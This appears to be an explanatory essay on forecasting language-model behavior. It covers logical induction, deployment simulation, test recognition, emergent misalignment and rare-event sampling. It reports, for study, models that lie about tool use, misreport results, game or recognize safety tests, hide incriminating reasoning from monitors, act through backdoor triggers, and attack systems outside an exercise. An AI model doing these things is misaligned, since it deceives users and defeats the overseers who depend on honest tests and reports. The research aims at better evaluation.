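For example, suppose the server reports that the network answered yes to the first question, but the price of that statement stays at 30 cents. A trader can buy a share every day and gain 70 cents each time, forever. Traders can also profit without knowing anything about the network. If "yes" costs 30 cents and "no" costs 60, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and collect $1 whichever is right. A logical inductor's prices for the two therefore have to approach a total of $1, even for questions the server won't reach for a long time. This restores a weaker form of coherence,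 in which the reasoner has to obey a logical relationship only if a fast program could keep making money from violations of it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such prices exist by giving an algorithm that computes them. For any single trader, the algorithm can find prices at which that trader gains at most 2^-n dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true, so its total gain stays below $1. It can do this because the rules require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. If a trader would buy a share at 20 cents and sell it at 40, it does neither at some price in between. The algorithm then combines all the traders into one big trader, adding a new one each day and limiting each one's budget. If any trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so the algorithm only needs to set prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

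*Math for AI safety* (2026) applies the idea to programs that decide whether to cooperate by trying to prove things about each other. Such a program either finds the proof it needs within its time limit or doesn't. Logical induction would give the program a degree of confidence while it is still searching.

### Predicting answers before computing them

The traders get more time each day, so the interesting questions are ones that get harder even faster. One example uses a language model with no limit on how much text it can handle. Given question n, it reasons for 2^n tokens and then answers yes or no. The statement "the answer to question n is yes" takes almost no time to write down, but by question 40 the run is about a trillion tokens long, and the server running the model falls further behind with each question.

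Suppose 30% of the answers are yes in the long run, and no fast method can pick out an endless series of questions with a different percentage. The weights determine every answer, but the answers are pseudorandom for this reasoner, meaning that they look like tosses of a biased coin to anyone with this much computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of "yes" on question n, checked on day n, approaches 0.3 as n grows. If it stayed at 0.2, a trader could keep buying shares for 20 cents that pay 30 cents on average. For the same reason, a logical inductor gives about a 10% chance to a very late digit of π being a 7, if no fast method can predict the digit.

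Here, a probability of 0.3 means that the model answers yes to 30% of the questions that the reasoner can't tell apart in the time available. A reasoner with a better method would need different probabilities. If half the questions mention money, and the model answers yes to 50% of those and 10% of the others, the overall rate is 30%. But a trader that checks for the word "money" could exploit a price of 0.3 on every question, so the prices have to move toward 0.5 for questions that mention money and 0.1 for the others.

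A logical inductor can also become nearly certain of answers that nobody has computed. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a fast program can generate an endless list of provable statements, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Their example is a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Anyone can prove a single case by running the program on that input. A trader can buy a share whenever the price is below 99 cents, wait for the run to finish, collect $1 and start again. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor doesn't allow that, so the price must eventually stay at 99 cents or higher. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough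 of them.

In the same way, if the imaginary language model answers yes to every even-numbered question, the price of "yes" on those questions must approach 1 well before the server reaches them. This only requires a trader that can detect the pattern, even if it has no explanation for it.

The probabilities of the individual cases approach 1, but if nobody can prove that the slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the probability of that general statement never does. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this is partly unavoidable, because no computable method can both be logically consistent in the limit and become certain of every true generalization as it sees more examples. Research on such limits continues, for instance in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), which is about computable inductive logics.

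### One network today

These guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no algorithm can work out, for every provable statement, a day after which its price is sure to stay close to 1. Such an algorithm would let a computer decide whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible in general. They also show that a logical inductor would still be one if all its prices on the 23rd day were set to zero. A probability's coming from a logical inductor is therefore no evidence that it is reliable today.

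A real language model can receive only finitely many different inputs, so, strictly speaking, a theorem about an endless list doesn't constrain predictions about it. Even for the imaginary model with its endless list, the theorems allow any finite number of mistakes. If that model gave dangerous answers to only a million of the questions, a logical inductor could have been almost sure that each of those answers would be safe.

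Predictions can also look bad when the probabilities are right. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each block are either all true or all false, depending on whether a very hard-to-compute digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't compute these digits should give each statement 50%. But after a block of a billion true statements, nearly all the statements the reasoner gave 50% will have turned out true. A flaw that affects many of a network's outputs could likewise make a tester's predictions look bad even if the probabilities were right.

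The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds each day's prices by brute-force search, and it cannot be focused on the question a developer cares about. The paper calls it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

For a single network, ordinary random sampling is much more useful than logical induction because it gives an estimate with a known margin of error, which logical induction does not. A faster way to get an estimate is to calculate it from the weights, treating quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. More often, people look at what the network has done on similar inputs and judge for themselves which inputs are similar enough.

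## Generalizing from tests and past use

Suppose a tester asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to tidy 1,000 folders. In 20 of them, the agent deletes a file the user wanted to keep, so the tester expects it to do this about 2% of the time. This is a behavioral generalization, a claim that in situations of type S, the model does B at about rate r. Here S is requests to tidy a folder, B is deleting a wanted file, and r is 2%. Like any behavior rate, r depends on the input distribution, in this case on how often the folders are messy or neat.

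The tester has seen only that a judge flagged 20 of 1,000 outputs. Predicting what will happen to next year's users requires four more premises: the tested folders are like the users' folders, the judge labeled the outputs correctly, the agent did not act differently because it recognized a test, and neither the agent nor its users will change much afterwards. The standard error here is about 0.4 percentage points, but it measures only random sampling variation and would be just as small if all four premises were false.

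### Hard prompts and ordinary use

Many safety tests use prompts chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Such tests find weaknesses efficiently, but their failure rates can be far from those in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report both rates for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The model broke the harassment policy on 21% of the challenging prompts, more than 300 times the rate of 0.063% in its replies to ChatGPT users.

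A model that fails more often than another on the same hard prompts can still fail less often in use. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the rate in use fell from about 25 to 16 per 100,000 replies.

Records of real use avoid the problem of hand-picked prompts, but they come from particular users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overselling success in about 2% of them, and of evading monitoring in another 2% or so. The sessions came from a public dataset and the research organization Transluce's own traffic, so the rates might be quite different for other users, such as programmers at a bank.

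Tests can also be too short. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, and now advises that tests match real runs in length as well as subject.

### Replaying old conversations

Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, replaces hand-picked prompts with a random sample of recent ones. It takes a conversation that a user had with an older model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking, following written instructions, labels each reply for the behaviors of interest. The share of replies flagged for a behavior is the forecast rate of that behavior in the new model.

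Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviors in about 1.3 million conversations that users had between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models of the GPT-5 series. Eleven of the behaviors were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample excluded business accounts, programming tools and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore apply to a narrower S than all ChatGPT use.

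The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the team registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance. It filed a first set on March 6, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed a revised set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so nobody could have fitted the revised forecasts to the results. Five of the 20 forecasts show how much the accuracy varied. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

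| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. Errors in the tail are near a factor of ten, and the worst for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so these require special sampling methods.

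The simulation predicted changes better than the challenging prompts did. In 13 cases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in seven.

The simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will behave like the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). Williams and colleagues point out that it did better on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3 of the other 9. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviors that changed, and nobody knows before a release which ones those will be, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Still, only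 the simulation could have shown OpenAI in advance that the rate of lying about tools would triple.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from real use, or because users' conversations have changed since the old ones took place. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues first had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with what it had done there. The conversations were the same kind in both cases, so any gap came from the simulation. They then isolated the effect of the change in conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies in those conversations with its simulated replies in conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment.

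Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between its software and what OpenAI runs for real users, which it has since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model in July, gives a median simulation error of a factor of 1.2. That figure comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so it doesn't include the effect of changing users. OpenAI also couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

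The method's best find was calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues audited a simulation of GPT-5.1 by having an automated system read the simulated replies and look for misconduct that nobody had listed yet. They concluded that such an audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release. This was a fairly easy case, because the behavior was common and they already knew about it. The method's worst miss, the 21-fold error for GPT-5.4, was an underestimate of the same behavior.

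An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kinds of misconduct. The team calculates that the audit would have caught any that occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit detects every kind of misconduct that appears at least ten times in the sample, and the only evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking.

Outsiders can't repeat any of this because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing them. With 100,000 of these conversations, the method's predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, the method also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behavior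 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Predictions from the public data were much less accurate for the kinds of misconduct associated with longer tasks and tool use. In a companion analysis that added two older models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times larger for six such behaviors than for the rest. About two-thirds of its WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

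### Errors by the judge

When a behavior is rare, even a good grader can give a badly wrong estimate of its rate. Suppose the behavior occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other replies. It will flag 9 real cases and about 100 false ones, so the measured rate is almost 11 times too high. If the true rate doubles in the next model, the number of flagged replies rises only from about 109 to 118.

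Checking forecasts after a release doesn't reveal such mistakes if the same grader labels both the simulated and the real replies, as in Deployment Simulation. The forecast and the measured rate can then match even though both are wrong.

Some behaviors are also hard to judge from the reply alone. Williams and colleagues count a fact as fabricated if the model presents it as true although its private reasoning indicates otherwise, so the grader has to read the reasoning, which outside evaluators usually can't do. When the team hid the reasoning from the grader in the WildChat experiment, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviors rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors roughly tripled for one of these behaviors, concealed uncertainty.

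Even a grader with full access depends on the reasoning being informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 programming tasks from the company's own staff, in which a monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misconduct for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor judged misconduct from the models' reasoning, and according to the card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Part of the drop in flagged cases could therefore be due to Astra's reasoning revealing less.

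### Tests that a model recognizes

Conventional tests are often easy to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or tests. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, apparently because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. It labeled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, so it could hardly distinguish simulated conversations from real ones.

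A model's reasoning sometimes turns to how someone might grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls metagaming. In one comparison, this happened in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, but in 62% and 76% of runs on two groups of alignment tests.

Simulations are less convincing when the model uses tools. A new model may run a command that the old one never ran, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI has another language model simulate the tool's response, using the original records and a copy of the code. When a judge compared real and simulated runs of GPT-6 Astra, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the original traffic, which came from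 several models.

Test recognition seems to be spreading among models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models within a few months. Recognition also affects tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases the model identified the test and decrypted the answers, so its correct answers in those cases are poor evidence that it can find such information.

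A test result is still valid if the model recognizes the test but acts the same anyway. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance". According to the post, Anthropic reports how often its Mythos 5.2 model treats a situation as a test but gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behavior. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge using readouts of the model's internal state linked such recognition to something the model chose to do.

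Experiments so far disagree about the effect. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when watched. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose had a large effect, and true and false descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in real use.

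A few days later, the LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported a different result for a new Anthropic model. On a task with a tempting way to cheat, adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line cut cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a couple of days on this single task and calls the result very tentative. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding better than it first seems.

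Recognizing a test affects different models in different directions, so testers can't yet correct for it. They can partly address the problem by dropping the runs in which a model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this with its programming tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Researchers can look for this directly by suppressing the model's internal signs of recognition, as in the experiment described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

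Outside testers were more cautious about Astra. The evaluation company Apollo Research found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and concluded that its low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. In simulated hacking exercises run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. If it did so only because it correctly guessed that the internet was fake, those attacks are weak evidence about what it would do on the real internet.

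### After the test

A behavior's rate can also change without a new model release. For the typical behavior in Williams and colleagues' data, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI may cause some of this variation by editing its standing instructions while a model is in use. The rest presumably comes from users, whose requests change with the seasons, the news and the features they have just discovered. The team suggests sampling only the most recent conversations, which should help with gradual drift but not when a new feature lets people do something they have never done before.

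Companies also train models further on their own data. A company that fine-tuned a model on its code would only need to repeat the tests on code if the training didn't affect the model's behavior in other domains. In their 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues tested whether training in one domain affects behavior in others. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked it about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

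On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. A control experiment used the same kind of code, but in response to users who asked for insecure examples for a computer security class. It produced no such effect, so the code alone did not cause the misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. This version gave misaligned answers to other questions mostly when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

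A test result can stop holding after someone trains the model on an apparently unrelated task. Not all fine-tuning has this effect, and the control shows that a small change in the examples can prevent it. But no one could have established that from the subject of the training data.

### Ability profiles and character

Each generalization so far concerns a particular kind of situation. People also make broader ones, for instance that a model is good at logic or that it is honest, and use them to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested.

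Lexin Zhou and colleagues worked out a precise version for abilities in a 2025 paper on general scales for AI evaluation. They defined 18 scales for what a question demands, such as knowledge of a science or the ability to keep track of one's own uncertainty, and had a language model rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on each. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A simple curve with this property is

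Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))),

where θ is the ability, d is the demand and a sets how steeply success falls off. If θ = 3 and a = 2, the model should answer 88% of questions at level 2 correctly and 12% at level 4.

Real questions involve several demands at once, so Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict success from all 18 ratings together. It predicted better than programs that worked from the text of the question, and its advantage was clearest on kinds of tasks missing from its training data. The ratings help there because a question on an unfamiliar subject may still combine demands in a familiar way. However, the program only predicts whether a model can do a task, and a model with every skill needed to delete a file safely may still delete it carelessly.

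Predicting what a model tends to do requires something more like a character trait, and Sheahan and Carroll found some evidence that such traits exist. They had a grader look for any misaligned behavior in 15 models' replies to ordinary WildChat prompts, then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for creating elaborate scenarios that tempt a model into serious misconduct. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order in both. This could mean that models that behave well in everyday chat also tend to behave well under temptation. Sheahan and Carroll add that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults such as making things up, in which case the agreement is little evidence about serious misconduct. They don't know which explanation is right.

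Emergent misalignment also resembles a trait, since training in one domain affected many others in a similar direction. But about four in five answers to those eight questions were still acceptable, so calling the model "misaligned" doesn't reliably predict any single reply. Calling a model "honest" can mislead too. On peralice's collection of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model. It seemed almost unbelievably honest at first, but a closer look showed that it had misreported the numbers in some of its own solutions.

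### Leaving out the internals

These predictions don't require anyone to understand the network or even have its weights. Tests can also cover the whole deployed system, which an analysis of the weights would not. People can check a forecast such as "16 cases per 100,000 replies" within weeks and learn how far to trust the next one.

Test results alone don't show how far a pattern extends. Suppose a tester who doesn't know how the small alarm network works tries it only on inputs between 0 and 0.8. The alarm never sounds, because it sounds only when the two inputs differ by more than 0.9. A second network whose output is always zero would produce the same results. For inputs in that range, "the alarm never sounds" is correct for both networks, and random testing supports it well.

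If the inputs can go up to 1, the claim is false for the first network and still true for the second. A million more tests below 0.8 would not distinguish the two networks, but the single input (0.95, 0.02) would. With a language model, the tester usually doesn't know where the corresponding boundary lies, so extending a test result to new situations depends on judging whether they resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect the network's behavior. Experience with earlier models can support that judgment, but models with the same test scores may follow different rules, and finding out requires either a well-chosen new input or a look inside the network.

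## Sampling methods for rare behaviors

A tester can pick the right situations and still miss a behavior if it is too rare to appear in the number of runs. Deployment Simulation, for instance, can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages. When a behavior never appears in a test, how much that rules out depends on the number of runs.

Let p be the behavior rate, and suppose a tester runs the model n times on independent draws from the right input distribution. Each run has probability 1 − p of not showing the behavior, so the probability that none of the n runs shows it is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is very close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. If the rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of such tests would show the behavior at least once. When no run shows it, statisticians therefore treat 3/n as an upper limit on the rate, with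 95% confidence.

After a million clean runs, the upper limit on the rate is thus 3 in a million, or 3,000 events in a billion queries. Lowering the limit to one expected event in a billion queries would take 3 billion clean runs. The true rate could be far below the limit, or even zero.

Measuring a rate takes even more runs than putting an upper bound on it. The relative error of a count is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, so an error of 10% requires about 100 events. If the behavior occurs once in a million runs, collecting that many events takes about 100 million runs.

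The limit is weaker if the judge misses cases. If the judge catches only half, the limit rises from 3/n to 6/n. It is weaker still if the runs are not independent. A tester who samples 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts has a million runs but only 1,000 prompts. If each prompt either always or never produces the behavior, the limit on the share of prompts that produce it is 3 in 1,000.

### Ten thousand replies to one request

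Angell and colleagues looked for harmful replies that a prompt produces only occasionally. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and sampled 10,000 replies to each from five small open-weight models. The requests used none of the tricks people use to get around a model's training. For comparison, the researchers also took a single reply to each request at temperature 0. A language model trained as a judge scored every reply for harm. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful reply.

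| Model | In the single reply at temperature 0 | At least once in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests for which at least one of the 10,000 replies was harmful, not the share of all replies that were harmful. The number of replies also affects comparisons between models. Llama-3.1-8B looked slightly safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but less safe with more than about 1,000 replies per request.

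Judge errors could explain some of this. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests through errors alone. This judge's error rate must usually be lower, since it flagged no replies for 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, but it may be higher on another model's style of refusal.

The experiment used about 3 million replies per model and can barely detect probabilities below one in 10,000. The methods below are meant to estimate smaller probabilities with fewer runs. No sampling method can guarantee a small relative error for every network, so each relies on some feature of the particular case.

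### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws replies from a different model that shows the behavior often, then corrects for the difference. Call the model under test the target and the other one the proposal. Write P(y) for the probability that the target gives reply y, and Q(y) for the proposal's probability of the same reply. The tester draws N replies from the proposal and computes

p ≈ (1/N) × the sum of P(y)/Q(y) over the replies that show the behavior.

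The ratio P(y)/Q(y) is the reply's weight. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 replies from the proposal are harmful, and each of those 200 is 20,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the target. Each then has a weight of 1/20,000, so the weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives a rate of 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 6% of that rate. Plain sampling would need around 25 million replies to match that precision.

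Here the prompt is fixed and the output is random. The importance weights are easy to compute when both models' token probabilities are available, because the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Finding a good proposal is harder. It should produce harmful replies often, but they should be the same ones the target would occasionally produce, in about the same proportions.

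Angell and colleagues made their proposals by adjusting the target model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output, so that the model refused less often. This requires access to the network's weights. Stronger adjustment produces more harmful replies, but it also makes them less like the target's own, so the importance weights vary more and the estimate gets noisier. The team therefore chose the strength automatically, using a tenth of the requests, and blended the adjusted model with the original.

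With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities of around 10^-4. It also worked for two faults that can arise from innocent questions, flattering the user and making things up. For these faults, it helped most when the fault was rare.

These comparisons left out every request for which plain sampling found no examples of the behavior, since there was no figure to compare with. They are therefore a good check at rates of one in 1,000 but a poor one at much lower rates. The method also produced estimates such as 5 × 10^-12, which are too small to confirm by counting samples.

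The rate of a behavior on one prompt may be a poor guide to its rate on a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful replies. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. Plain sampling supported the general pattern. When the team sampled 100 replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of a group of original requests and to 61% of their worst paraphrases.

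### Failures that the proposal misses

The importance sampling estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the target can. This means that the estimate's average over many repetitions is correct, but a single estimate can still be far from the true rate. Suppose the target in the example has a second kind of harmful reply, with a probability of 4 in 100,000, so that the true rate is 5 in 100,000. The proposal makes the first kind common but gives the second kind a probability of only one in a million.

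In 999 out of 1,000 experiments, the tester's 1,000 samples will include none of the second kind. The estimate will be 1 in 100,000, which is five times too low, with an apparent standard error of 6%. In the remaining experiment, one reply of the second kind will appear with a weight of 40 and raise the estimate to 4%, about 800 times too high. The estimates average to the correct value over all the experiments.

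*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, whose method changes the proposal's weights instead of its activations, gives a formula for this. If r is the share of the proposal's replies that show the behavior, the variance of the estimate, divided by p², is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term shrinks as the behavior becomes more common under the proposal. The second contains χ² (chi-squared), which is zero when the proposal makes every harmful reply more likely by the same factor and grows when it boosts some replies more than others. With only the first kind of reply, r is 0.2 and χ² is 0, which gives the 6% error. Adding the second kind raises χ² to about 128,000 and the true standard error to 25 times the rate.

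The tester can't see this in the data. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that estimates of χ² are least reliable where the proposal's coverage is worst, because the sample is missing the replies that contribute most to χ². Blending in some of the target model sets a lower bound on the proposal's probabilities, but 1,000 samples can still miss a kind of reply that is rare under the target.

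Long replies make matching harder because the weight is a product with one factor per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of more than 17,000.

The paper's method builds the proposal without needing examples of the rare behavior, using a signal that should rise as the behavior becomes more likely. For example, if an agent might gain extra permissions and then delete something important, the signal could be the probability of a delete command. It doesn't matter much if the signal is also high for some harmless replies, since they only waste samples. But if it is low for some harmful replies, the proposal may never learn to produce them, and later steps in the procedure can't recover them.

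The method did well in tests on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 10^-9. For events rarer than 10^-7, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used to train the proposal. But some individual estimates were rough. With 128 samples each on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of the estimates for those events fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. The events were simple, such as certain tokens appearing in the text, and the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

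A random walk among complete replies is an alternative to building a proposal. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to explore a small story-writing model's unusual outputs, mainly those with unusual readability. The walk changes a reply a little at a time, so it can have trouble reaching an isolated group of replies. The weight-changing method's developers tried the walk on their own events, and it found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10^-5. However, they were testing a competing method on tasks it was not designed for.

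Importance sampling also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. A harmless reply typically has a weight of around 1, because the proposal makes it neither much more nor much less likely. In the example with 1,000 samples, wrongly flagging one such reply would add about 0.001 to the estimate, which is 100 times the rate being measured. To catch such mistakes, a person can read the flagged replies, starting with those that have the largest weights.

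### Nested conditional sampling

Another approach divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. It needs a score that measures how close an output comes to the behavior. If the behavior means reaching a score of t, the tester picks lower thresholds t1 < t2 < … < t and uses

p = Pr(score ≥ t1) × Pr(score ≥ t2, given score ≥ t1) × … × Pr(score ≥ t, given the threshold before it).

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied this to excessively long responses. Their program, RARETRAP, uses the number of tokens as the score. In one experiment, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would generate at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short random prompt.

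RARETRAP began with 1,000 prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens, so 878 became the first threshold. The program then made small random changes to the 100 prompts behind those responses, keeping a change only if the new response still reached 878 tokens. It continued until it had 1,000 prompts again, counting the 100 it started from. The longest tenth of the responses now had at least 1,719 tokens, and another round raised the threshold to 8,118. In the last group, 335 of the 1,000 responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore

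0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling would have found about one case in the same number, too few for a useful estimate. The advantage grows quickly as events get rarer. On paper, the same procedure would reach a rate of one in a billion with 8,200 responses.

RARETRAP's accuracy at that depth is unknown. Eshra and colleagues compared it with plain sampling in four settings and found that its average over five runs fell within the expected range each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover. The prompts in the later groups are variations on a few survivors, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent draws.

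Tied scores cause a smaller error. The calculation counts each step as 0.1, but if many responses score exactly at the threshold, the true share might be 0.15. Three such steps would make the estimate about 70% too low. The current program does not correct for this.

RARETRAP requires only sending prompts and reading responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. Randomness is supposed to come only from the input, so the team ran the open-weight models at temperature 0. They left GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their providers' default settings, so for those two models randomness also came from the output.

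The bigger limitation is that the prompts hardly resemble what people type. Eshra and colleagues need prompts that a program can change in small steps, so they draw 200 random numbers and convert them into 40 tokens, using a small language model's table of token representations. This gives a precisely defined input distribution. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

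Changing the small model that supplies the table changes the distribution of prompts, and therefore the measured rates. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B ran past 20,000 tokens on 30.5% of prompts built from its own table, but on only 1.8% of prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's table. For one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, the corresponding rates were 54.5% and 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues say that such figures are for comparing models on the same prompts and do not estimate how often users will see the behavior.

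Nested sampling, like importance sampling, can miss a group of failures. It reaches a behavior through near misses, so it needs failures to have them. It suits response length well, because a response of 8,000 tokens is an intermediate step toward one of 20,000. But for Hilton's model that misbehaves only when the year is 2032, prompts about 2031 may score no higher than unrelated prompts, in which case raising the score threshold does not bring the samples closer to the failure.

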